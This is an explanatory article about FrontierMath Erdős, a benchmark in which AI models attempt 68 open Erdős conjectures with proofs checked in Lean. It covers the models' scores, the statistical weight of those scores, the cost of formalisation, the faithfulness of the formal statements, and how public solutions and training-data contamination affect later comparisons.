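Problem 1 shows why no answer program could have labelled these conjectures. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have 16 subsets, no two of which have the same sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest member of any set of n whole numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. A program can search sets of four or five numbers, but the question covers every n, so no finite search can settle it. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no, because for any fixed fraction, some large enough set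 has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

Earlier tests of open problems asked for an object that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, one of these tests, FrontierMath: Open Problems, admits only problems whose solutions a computer can verify. That rules out most research questions, which ask for a general proof. A task is also impossible if the object doesn't exist, and Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that this is true of 10% to 40% of the problems in that test. In FrontierMath Erdős, a false conjecture is still a fair task because the model can disprove it. The only exception would be a conjecture that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

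Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Astra also disproved problem 1 during this run, but that didn't count because it cost $405.

In extra attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra raised the number of conjectures it had solved to five. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. Astra solved two of the five in only one of three tries each, so a single attempt at each conjecture probably understates what the model can do.

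A score of zero is weak evidence about a model's ability. A model with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 68 conjectures about 6% of the time, so the four models that scored zero could differ considerably in ability. Astra's lead of two conjectures would not be significant by itself either. Repeated attempts make the lead more convincing, because Astra solved the same two conjectures every time it tried them, ten times in all, while each of the other models failed both.

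The requirement to write the proof in Lean also lowers scores. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

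The results also depend on translating each conjecture faithfully into Lean. *FormalProofBench* (2026), a set of 200 graduate-level problems, warns that faulty translations are common in such tests. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An automatic process translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Checking 18 statements is far less work than refereeing proofs. The statements are public, so anyone can inspect the results.

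The problems are also being solved quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems in that release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI's model attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of them, but at the time nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The rest need human readers, and First Proof required thirty experts for 39 submissions. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, notes that even the Riemann hypothesis was solved on 20 November by an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models.

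Once a solution is public, later models may train on it. Epoch AI plans to leave out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. For a model trained on data up to November, that would leave at most 51 conjectures. The two that earned GPT-6 Astra its 3% score would be excluded, so its score on the remaining set would be zero. This keeps the comparison fair but removes the problems that have proved easiest for AI, which are the most likely to distinguish between weaker models.

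Open problems are difficult to replace. VeRA can generate a new problem from an existing specification in milliseconds, but nobody can produce a new Erdős conjecture of a chosen difficulty on demand. Bloom has already chosen the open ones he considered hardest and most interesting, so any others taken from the same list would probably be easier or less important. Mathematicians can pose new questions, but nobody knows how hard they are until someone solves them.
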